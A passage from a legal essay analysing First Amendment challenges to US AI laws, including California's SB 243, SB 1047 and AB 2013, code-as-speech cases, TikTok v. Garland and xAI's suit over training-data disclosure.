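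California could fairly reply that the law requires operators to have a protocol, lets them write it themselves, and doesn't punish them for each sentence that gets through. A court could also read "self-harm content" as content that would help or push a vulnerable user to hurt himself. On that reading, the law looks much more like a safeguard than a ban on a subject.

The third set of duties applies when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI and, by default, give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. *Paxton* and *Ginsberg* support the limit on images, and telling a child to engage in sexual conduct is close to solicitation, which states already punish. SB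 243 burdens adults less than the Texas law because it does not require anyone to prove their age. *Paxton* gives less support to the break reminders because they do not concern sexual content, but the reminders apply whatever the conversation is about.

### What separated the rules that survived

The Texas age-check law and Minnesota's older ban on sharing private images both restrict speech by content, and both survived on the merits. Each closely fits something courts already let states do. Texas borrowed its definition from obscenity law and used it only to keep material from minors. Minnesota had no First Amendment exception to rely on, so it wrote its ban narrowly enough to pass strict scrutiny. AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud law but left out the requirements that keep those exceptions narrow.

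AB 2839's political subject matter made its other defects much worse. Officials and rival campaigns can use a vague rule about what could harm a candidate to threaten critics during an election, whereas a vague rule about sexual images may deter some artists. Colorado's law did not concern elections, but it drew the same kind of suspicion because it permitted one side of a moral dispute and forbade the other. If SB 243's self-harm duty or Minnesota's nudification ban fails, a loose definition is the likelier reason, since neither was written to favour an opinion.

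Minnesota could narrow its loose definition to what people ordinarily call nudity, and exempt consenting adults and pictures of public interest. Adding an intent requirement would be harder, because the older ban punished people who chose to share a particular picture, whereas a developer rarely knows about any one picture its model makes. Minnesota could instead borrow from SB 243, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing sexual images for minors.

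## SB 1047 and laws that require safeguards

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to make their most powerful AI models reasonably safe before releasing them. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It is still the clearest American proposal to require safeguards. California's later law, SB 53, mostly requires companies to publish the safeguards they have.

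The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, in which he agreed that the state must adopt safety protocols but wanted them to rest on better evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not veto the bill to protect free speech, though other critics argued that it violated the First Amendment. No court reviewed the bill, so critics would raise that objection again if a legislature tried to pass a similar one.

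### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some models made by retraining those. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
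- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

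The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for a later violation.

None of these duties concerned a model's political outlook. The last item on the list of harms was loosely worded, and an ambitious attorney general might have tried to apply it to misinformation. But that would have been very difficult, because the harm had to be comparable to mass death or $500 million of damage.

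### Code as speech

The critics argued that a model's weights are a kind of computer code and that code is speech. They also argued that a model's outputs are speech, so a state may not order a developer to prevent them.

The first theory comes from disputes about encryption in the 1990s, when the federal government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a professor who wanted to publish the code of an encryption algorithm he had written. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write, to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court expressed no opinion on object code, the translated version that a computer runs. It later withdrew the decision to let more judges rehear the case, but the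 rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court also held that the government could regulate what code does if the regulation passed intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules would pass.

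*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit went further than *Junger* by accepting that even object code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because Congress was concerned with the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it conveyed.

These cases therefore help a developer less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. They help it get its claim heard, but the court that issued the only decision against the regulation later withdrew it.

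A recent decision about guns makes even the first step harder. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making firearms with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered as gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score does not make anything happen just by existing. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it may be a very instructive way to teach bank robbery.

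Under Krause's approach, a court considers the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. She also read *Sorrell* narrowly, treating the Supreme Court's remark that disseminating information is speech as unnecessary to its decision. On that reading, a file is not protected simply because it contains information, which weakens a developer's argument that its model weights are protected speech.

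Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, slightly overstates the ruling by saying it held that pure code is not protected. The panel did not decide whether the gun files were speech. It upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because the complaint did not explain what the files were or how people used them, and Defense Distributed had turned down a chance to add those facts.

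The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that a court should consider what code does only when deciding whether the government is justified in regulating it. Courts take this approach to incitement, which they analyse as speech even though it can start a riot. They also warn that plaintiffs will now need something close to expert testimony just to begin a lawsuit. Blackman and Flores cite a federal court in Florida that adopted Krause's test two weeks after her ruling and refused temporary relief for lack of facts.

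The proposed ordering would matter mainly for a badly drafted law, because a court that finds that a law doesn't regulate speech never asks whether the state went further than it needed to. It would make little difference to a law that could pass intermediate scrutiny anyway.

Edwards reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. According to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026), the justices held no conference in the last two weeks of November, so the petition appears to be still pending. The petition also raises a dispute about whether the case belongs in Texas or NewJersey, so the Court could take the case without addressing code.

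### The reply that models are tools

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers both of the critics' theories. Its writers disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment objection was weak. They discussed an earlier version of the bill, which required developers to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or else take precautions, but their reasoning also applies to the final version.

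They argue that model weights are not expressive, because no human writes the numbers and nobody can read them. They also argue, much as Salib does, that a general-purpose model's outputs are not the speech of its developer or its user. They conclude that a model is a tool that people can use for expression or for other purposes, such as designing proteins, so courts would review a safety law under intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

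The argument about weights is fairly convincing. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says more cautiously that weights function *primarily* as instructions for machines. That wording is safer because *Corley* accepted that object code can be speech, even though hardly anyone reads it. The Lawfare piece also relies on a test that asks whether something conveys a "particularized message", which *Hurley* refused to make a condition of protection.

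The argument about outputs, like Salib's, is weaker where a model follows written guidelines. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) describes how Anthropic's employees write a constitution for Claude and then train the model on it. This is some evidence that Claude's refusals and its handling of moral questions reflect people's decisions.

The Lawfare writers agree that, even if AI systems are tools, courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding them to criticise the government. So their theory would help a state defend safety rules but not impose political ones.

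The critics' theory is too broad. If all code were fully protected speech, a state would have trouble banning ransomware, and a carmaker could raise a free-speech defence when defective software caused a crash. Krause relied on similar examples. SB 1047 would also have left the developers it covered free to say whatever they liked about AI, including criticism of the bill itself.

### Securing and testing a model

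Neither theory fits all of SB 1047's duties equally well, because some of them come much closer to speech than others.

Of the safeguards these laws require, securing model weights has the least to do with speech. The storage clause of the hypothetical AI Responsibility Act would probably survive a free-speech challenge even if a court treated weights as information. SB 1047 had a similar clause, which required developers to provide reasonable protection against theft and misuse for the models they controlled.

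The shutdown duty is also mainly technical. It required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe when they would do so. A free-speech problem would arise if an official could order a company to shut down a model because of its output about an election.

Testers type requests and read the replies, so testing involves words, but it resembles checking a new car's brakes because the developer must find out a fact about its product. The developer does not have to endorse anything or show the exchange to the public. SB 1047 also required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which would raise the separate question of when a state can compel disclosure.

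Required tests could still be political, depending on what they measure. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid addresses a danger that exists whatever the attacker believes. But a required test of whether the model is fair to conservatives would raise the same objection as the political-bias audits in Senator Blackburn's bill. SB 1047 avoided this problem by linking its required tests to critical harm.

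### Withholding a model

A ban on release comes closer to regulating speech because, if a model or its outputs are speech, the ban stops that speech before anyone can hear it. Lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint, and courts presume it is invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

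A developer would argue that banning a model over a few dangerous answers is like shutting down a newspaper over one dangerous article. The state would compare the ban to grounding an aircraft until the manufacturer fixes a fault. The state's comparison seems better for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer can release the model once it has added adequate safeguards, and in the meantime it can say what it likes by other means, including its older models.

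The developer might also argue that the ban is content-based, because an examiner has to read a model's outputs to decide whether the model is dangerous. But in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule about signs is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. A court could treat the outputs as evidence of what the model can do, much as the court in *Corley* looked at what the DVD program could do. Intermediate scrutiny would then be the likely test. The outcome is less certain if the only danger is written instructions, because the state would then be withholding the model because of the information it might give someone.

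Another advantage of SB 1047 was that it did not require a licence. The developer made its own assessment, and the attorney general had to go to court to challenge it. Licensing schemes worry courts because an official with a vague standard can reject speakers he dislikes without admitting the reason. "Unreasonable risk" is a fairly vague standard, although negligence law routinely uses similar words. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. The Supreme Court's film censorship cases suggest that these protections might be clear criteria, a short deadline for the official's decision, and quick review by a judge.

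The federal government had few of these protections when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after receiving an export-control directive, although it disputed the security concerns behind the order (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). Two weeks later the government let the company restore access to a stronger model, Mythos 5, for a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Fable later returned to general use. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the restrictions, but the suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether releasing a model is speech.

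The government also used export controls against Bernstein. They stopped him from sharing the text of his own algorithm, which other cryptographers could read. Most of Fable's users, by contrast, wanted a service and never saw the weights, but many of them used it to write.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and retrain it. A ban on publishing weights burdens speech more than a ban on offering a chatbot, but the state has a stronger reason to impose it.

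Releasing a model's weights is a form of publication. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict the publication and use of open models. Researchers need weights to study how a model works. Users can also retrain an open model to change its political outlook, so a ban on open release would leave them more dependent on models that reflect the opinions of a few companies.

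How much this helps in court would depend on who sued. A university laboratory that publishes weights with a paper so that others can check its findings has the kind of evidence that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*, and it could probably satisfy Krause's test. A company that posts weights so that businesses can run a cheap customer-service bot would have a harder time, though it might argue that it also wants to make a point about openness. Defense Distributed could have pleaded similar facts about its files but chose not to.

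The state's stronger reason is that a release is irreversible. The developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop someone from removing the model's refusals through further training. SB 1047 therefore required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It did not forbid open release outright, and its shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer still controlled. But the Lawfare writers accept that a developer that could not show its model was safe would probably have had to keep the weights private.

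Under intermediate scrutiny, much would depend on how many harmless models the law also kept private. A ban on releasing any model above a certain size would block a large translation model as well as one that could help cause an epidemic. The state would have to explain why it could not instead test models before release, delay release, or give the weights to vetted researchers. It would have a much better case for a ban limited to models that failed a test for mass-casualty risk after experts tried to remove their safeguards. Even then, the developer could argue that the ban achieved little if an equally capable model was already on the internet.

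### Making a model refuse

A duty to make a model refuse certain requests comes closest to regulating speech, because the state decides which answers people may receive. Under SB 1047, a developer taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm would in practice have had to train its model to refuse some requests or block them with filters, even though the bill did not list forbidden answers.

Suppose a state directly required developers of frontier models to take reasonable measures to make their public chatbots refuse to give expert help with making or using weapons that can cause mass casualties. Suppose also that a court treats the chatbots' answers as speech, which is still unsettled after *Garcia*. The law would be content-based because it singles out a subject, so the state would first try to show that the answers belong to a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

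*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the best-known case on speech and violence, does not help the state much. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader for a rally speech that hinted at "revengeance". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot explaining how to make a weapon may not be advocating anything, and the user might need months to act on the explanation. The state would nearly always lose if *Brandenburg* governed every dangerous text.

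*Brandenburg* probably does not govern all AI outputs, because instructions differ from advocacy. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the killer had followed. The court said that *Brandenburg* did not protect speech that amounts to helping someone commit a crime. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

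The rule about speech integral to crime has a similar limit. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it join an illegal boycott. The picketing was part of the unlawful scheme, so the state could stop it. Likewise, a person who knowingly teaches a terrorist to build a weapon cannot avoid punishment by claiming that the lesson is protected speech. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach people how to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans such a crime.

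The state could require a chatbot to refuse a user who announced that he wanted to poison a city, and it would hardly need to satisfy strict scrutiny to defend that requirement. But a developer doesn't usually know what a user plans, and a careful terrorist would say that he was a student. The Lawfare article is therefore too confident when it says that the capabilities SB 1047 targeted would almost certainly fall into a category of speech that the government may restrict.

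#### Help for terrorists

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful to the state because the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered peaceful speech. Federal law forbids people to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group that was fighting Turkey, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations.

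The government asked the Supreme Court to treat the ban as a regulation of conduct under *O'Brien*. The Court refused because whether the activists broke the law depended on what they said. Teaching a specific skill or giving advice based on specialised knowledge was illegal, but sharing general knowledge was not. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test, but still upheld the ban by six votes to three. It accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful help could give a group legitimacy or free up its resources for violence.

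This helps the state in two ways. The distinction between specialised advice and general knowledge is close to the one a refusal law would need. The Court also let Congress ban harmless advice because of what it might lead to. That suggests the margin of safety Salib thinks a refusal law needs may be acceptable when the danger is grave and hard to measure.

But the Court limited its decision. The ban applied only to people who knew they were helping a designated group or one engaged in terrorism, and it left everyone free to praise the group independently. The Court expressly declined to say that Congress could apply the same rule to domestic organisations. A refusal law would apply to every chatbot user, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with terrorism. Courts may also be less willing to defer to a state legislature than to Congress and the president, who are responsible for foreign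 affairs.

#### Public information

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest thing to a test of weapons information itself. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and worked from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy was hampering public debate about nuclear weapons. The government argued that the article nevertheless contained data that the Atomic Energy Act made secret, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked its publication.

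Warren did not think the magazine's article would let someone build a bomb at home, but he feared it could help another country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information and made the injunction pointless. The case is weak authority because no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

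SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A refusal law would need a similar exception, because stopping a chatbot from repeating an encyclopaedia entry restricts speech without protecting anyone. But public availability is difficult to define. Morland's sources were public too, and the government objected to what he had made from them. A chatbot can likewise collect scattered facts and, unlike an encyclopaedia, can correct a user's mistakes. The exception should therefore apply to help that the user could have got elsewhere in a similar form, not to every answer whose separate facts are public.

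#### Strict scrutiny

If none of the exceptions applies to the whole law, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is plainly compelling. The developer would argue that the state could prevent them in less restrictive ways, such as punishing people who build weapons, controlling the materials they need, or requiring the company to report suspicious users. The state could answer that punishment comes too late after an attack that kills thousands, and that the other measures sometimes fail. It would need evidence for these claims, and evidence that the best chatbots give malicious amateurs real help they would not find in a library.

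Lawful research is a bigger difficulty, because scientists who develop vaccines or detect poisons sometimes need the same knowledge as an attacker, and journalists and arms-control experts may need some of it. A total ban would therefore be hard to defend. The law could apply only to the public version of a chatbot and let qualified researchers use another version after an identity check. This would burden them, as the law in *Lamont* burdened people who had to ask the Post Office for communist pamphlets. But registering to get help with a dangerous pathogen doesn't reveal anyone's politics, and *Paxton* shows that the Supreme Court will sometimes let a state require an identity check before people can get protected material. The state would have to publish neutral criteria for access. Otherwise, officials could admit researchers who agreed with them and exclude the rest.

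The law should also avoid restricting general discussion. A chatbot should still be able to explain the history of gas warfare, argue for nuclear disarmament or criticise the government's preparations for an epidemic. A duty to refuse anything that might "undermine biosecurity" could prevent all three, and would make it easier for officials to treat criticism of public-health policy as a safety problem.

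Finally, the law should require reasonable measures, not perfect results. A developer liable for every failure would make its chatbot refuse most questions about chemistry. When the Supreme Court upheld a content-based limit on how judicial candidates raise money, it said that a rule must be narrowly tailored but need not be "perfectly tailored". A refusal law with these limits would have a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, while one that banned "dangerous information" would probably fail.

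### National security after TikTok v. Garland

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much easier it is for the government to defend a rule that a court finds content-neutral. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Congress said China could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw.

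The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the law depended on who controlled the app, not on the content of its videos. It found that the concern about data was enough on its own to justify the law. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about national security and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. They also let Congress single out one company, because TikTok's size and foreign ownership made it a special danger.

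Every part of this reasoning could support a law on securing or testing models. A legislature would not have to wait for a catastrophe to act, and it could apply the law only to the largest developers if they posed the greatest danger. TikTok could keep operating under a new owner, just as a developer under SB 1047 could have released its model after making it safe. But the Court warned that its ruling was narrow, and it was reviewing an act of Congress based partly on classified evidence about a foreign adversary. A state worried about an American company would probably get less deference.

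The decision gives much less support to a law that requires a chatbot to refuse certain questions. Such a law regulates content, even if its purpose is national security, and *Humanitarian Law Project* is the better guide to how courts would review it.

The decision also gives little support to rules about political outlook, because the justices avoided relying on Congress's fear of manipulated content. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because people may disagree about whether the same conduct is covert manipulation or editorial discretion. A state that wanted to stop American developers from slanting their chatbots' answers would be relying on the same interest the Court declined to endorse, and *Moody* had rejected a similar aim six months earlier.

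As a result, the government may find it easier to defend a rule that keeps a whole model from the public than one that blocks a few of its answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if courts held that people have a right to use a language model however they like, the government would respond by stopping companies from training the most capable models or by controlling who could obtain them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants the courts to protect the creation and use of these models as expression. He would still allow regulation of the companies that build them, but he accepts that the First Amendment could make it harder for a government to regulate a model's values in detail.

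## AB 2013 and laws that require disclosure

On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The law is less demanding than a requirement to add safeguards, because developers can comply without changing their models. But it still compels them to speak, and since 2018 courts have struck down several disclosure laws that they would once have easily upheld. xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is now before the Ninth Circuit, which has blocked some of California's disclosure laws and let others stand.

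### What developers must publish

AB 2013 covers generative AI that is publicly available to Californians, whether or not they pay for it. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary has to address the twelve topics quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. Most are matters of record:

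- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the types of data points and their number, which can be a general range;
- whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates for training.

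The law also requires a developer to explain how its datasets further the system's intended purpose. If the developer cleaned or modified the data, it must explain why.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, not the data itself. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might tell her which dataset to check and the period it came from, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

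### xAI's objections

xAI sued at the end of December 2025, days before the first summaries were due. It set out its general view of compelled speech a few months later in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices.

The brief relies heavily on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached the charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, even though the percentage was a fact and donors might well have wanted to know it. It reasoned that making people say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech. xAI concludes that compelled speech is content-based and normally has to pass strict scrutiny, even when the speaker is a business and the statement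 is true.

xAI wants to stay silent for commercial reasons. It calls its training process the "secret sauce" that gives its models an edge, and says that publishing details would help its rivals. This is a less sympathetic reason than George Maynard's in *Wooley*, since a company that hides the size of a dataset is not refusing to profess a belief. Trade-secret law protects that interest more directly, and xAI has made trade-secret claims against AB 2013 as well. Still, *Riley* and *Hurley* both protect people who would rather not state a fact, so a court can't dismiss the free-speech claim just because the motive is money.

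The company also claimed that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, arguing that California wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" to pressure developers into changing the opinions their models express. If that were true, the state would be seeking the same result as the hypothetical neutrality clause, but through embarrassment instead of a direct order.

### Judge Bernal's order

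On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California refused to block the law while the case continues.

The viewpoint argument did not persuade Bernal. The phrase about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, a union group that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator. AB 2013 does not require developers to report on bias, and it does not let the state penalise a model because of its data. Bernal accepted that some people will use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, but he thought consumers were entitled to do that. Others might want to know whether a model was trained on enough medical data to be reliable.

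This part of the order is convincing. Customers are free to reject a chatbot because of its politics, a freedom the state does not have. The evidence of motive was also much weaker than in *Sorrell*, where the legislature's findings showed whom it was targeting.

Bernal then held that the summaries were probably commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has extended the category to compelled statements that inform people about an actual or potential transaction. In his view, the summaries required by AB 2013 do this by helping people choose between models.

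Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer* and so less favourable to California. He did so because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 does not concern advertisements. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. By his account, xAI had itself argued for *Zauderer*, even though that test would have made the law easier to defend.

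That test requires a substantial state interest, and xAI said it was far from clear that its training data was of any value to consumers. Bernal found this hard to believe if it meant that no consumer could ever learn anything useful from a summary. But he warned that consumers' curiosity alone is not usually a substantial interest, and that evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

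That warning mattered because he had chosen *Central Hudson*. To win at trial, California may need evidence that people use these summaries, and the illustrator's example suggests that such evidence could be hard to find. A more detailed summary would help her more, but it would also reveal more of what xAI wants to keep secret.

xAI had less success with its claim that the law was too vague to follow. It complained that the statute does not define "dataset", and Bernal noted that the company had used the word with ease throughout its complaint.

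### When a true statement is controversial

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) is the main reason states can no longer count on *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice telling patients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and giving a telephone number. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

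Before *NIFLA*, a state could defend a required statement as uncontroversial if nobody disputed its truth. The decision let companies respond that the topic itself was controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit has struggled with the distinction between disputed facts and controversial topics. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket could exceed federal guidelines on radiation exposure. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court said that the rule did not make shops take sides in a "heated political controversy".

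Later panels were stricter and rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry or roast starchy food. Scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide causes cancer in humans, and the court treated that disagreement as enough of a controversy, even though there was little political dispute about the chemical.

A state that required every powerful AI model to carry a warning that it "could cause mass deaths" would have the same trouble, since experts disagree about that too. AB 2013 mostly avoids the problem because the statements it requires are uncontroversial. A developer that says its dataset includes copyrighted books has not admitted that using them was illegal. But the law is in more danger if a court considers whether the topic is controversial, as one reading of *NIFLA* allows, because authors and publishers are suing AI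 companies over training on copyrighted work.

### Reports on hate speech and on harm to children

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two of California's disclosure requirements without deciding whether the disclosures were controversial, because it held that neither requirement involved commercial speech.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, which required social-media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderate posts. They had to say how, if at all, their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to provide statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category.

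Judge Milan Smith's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech. But he thought a company's opinions about its policies and its reasons for them were "different in character and kind". When California argued that the law was only about transparency, Smith asked what it made transparent. To complete the required report, a platform might have to reveal whether it considered campus protest slogans hate speech, or claims of election fraud misinformation.

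The reports therefore faced strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that they could survive it. Smith suggested that the state might instead require platforms to say whether they moderate certain kinds of speech, without having to define those kinds, or to publish a sample of removed posts, without having to explain the removals. He was careful not to say that either requirement would be constitutional.

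One passage in Smith's opinion in *X Corp.* causes difficulty for Bernal's order. The trial judge had suggested that a report is commercial speech if consumers might use it to decide whether to join a platform. Smith rejected this test because it would let a state make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, which some customers would want to know. Bernal called AB 2013's summaries commercial because they help people choose a model, which sounds similar. Usefulness to consumers cannot be enough by itself, so he also needs the point that training data is part of how the product works, whereas a manager's party membership is not. That distinction is sensible, and the rest of his order supports it.

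The other case was *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which shares its name with the later dispute about recommendation feeds. California had required online businesses whose services children were likely to use to assess whether those services could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit held that these assessments were not commercial speech because a business had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk. A company must decide which content harms children before it can report how much of it they might see. Parents would disagree about whether a frank article about sex or a violent news video is harmful.

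The businesses had to give these assessments only to the state's attorney general, on request, and the attorney general had to keep them confidential. The court held that the First Amendment still applied, because the state had made the businesses create the assessments. So a legislature cannot avoid First Amendment review by letting an AI developer file its views privately, although a private filing may be a lighter burden.

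The duty to "mitigate" also made the children's law much more intrusive than AB 2013. A company had to identify problems with its own content and then address them, whereas xAI can publish its summary without changing Grok.

### The climate-disclosure ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California laws on climate change. The decision is the court's most detailed recent attempt to separate disclosures a state may require from those it may not.

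The first law, SB 253, applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and divides their greenhouse-gas emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to customers' cars that burn its petrol. The second law, SB 261, would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated in its opinion that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

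A trial judge in Los Angeles had refused to block either law. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him only about Scopes 1 and 2. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, dissented in part.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that reports on Scope 1 and 2 emissions are commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. She wrote that they work "like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She also stressed that no company has to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's climate policy. She applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

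California offered three interests to justify its emissions disclosure rules, and the judge accepted two of them, informing investors and reducing emissions. Studies had found that companies cut their emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report on Scopes 1 and 2. She rejected the third, preventing misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. The state complained, for example, that some firms advertise themselves as green while lobbying against climate laws, but she did not think that was inherently misleading (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)).

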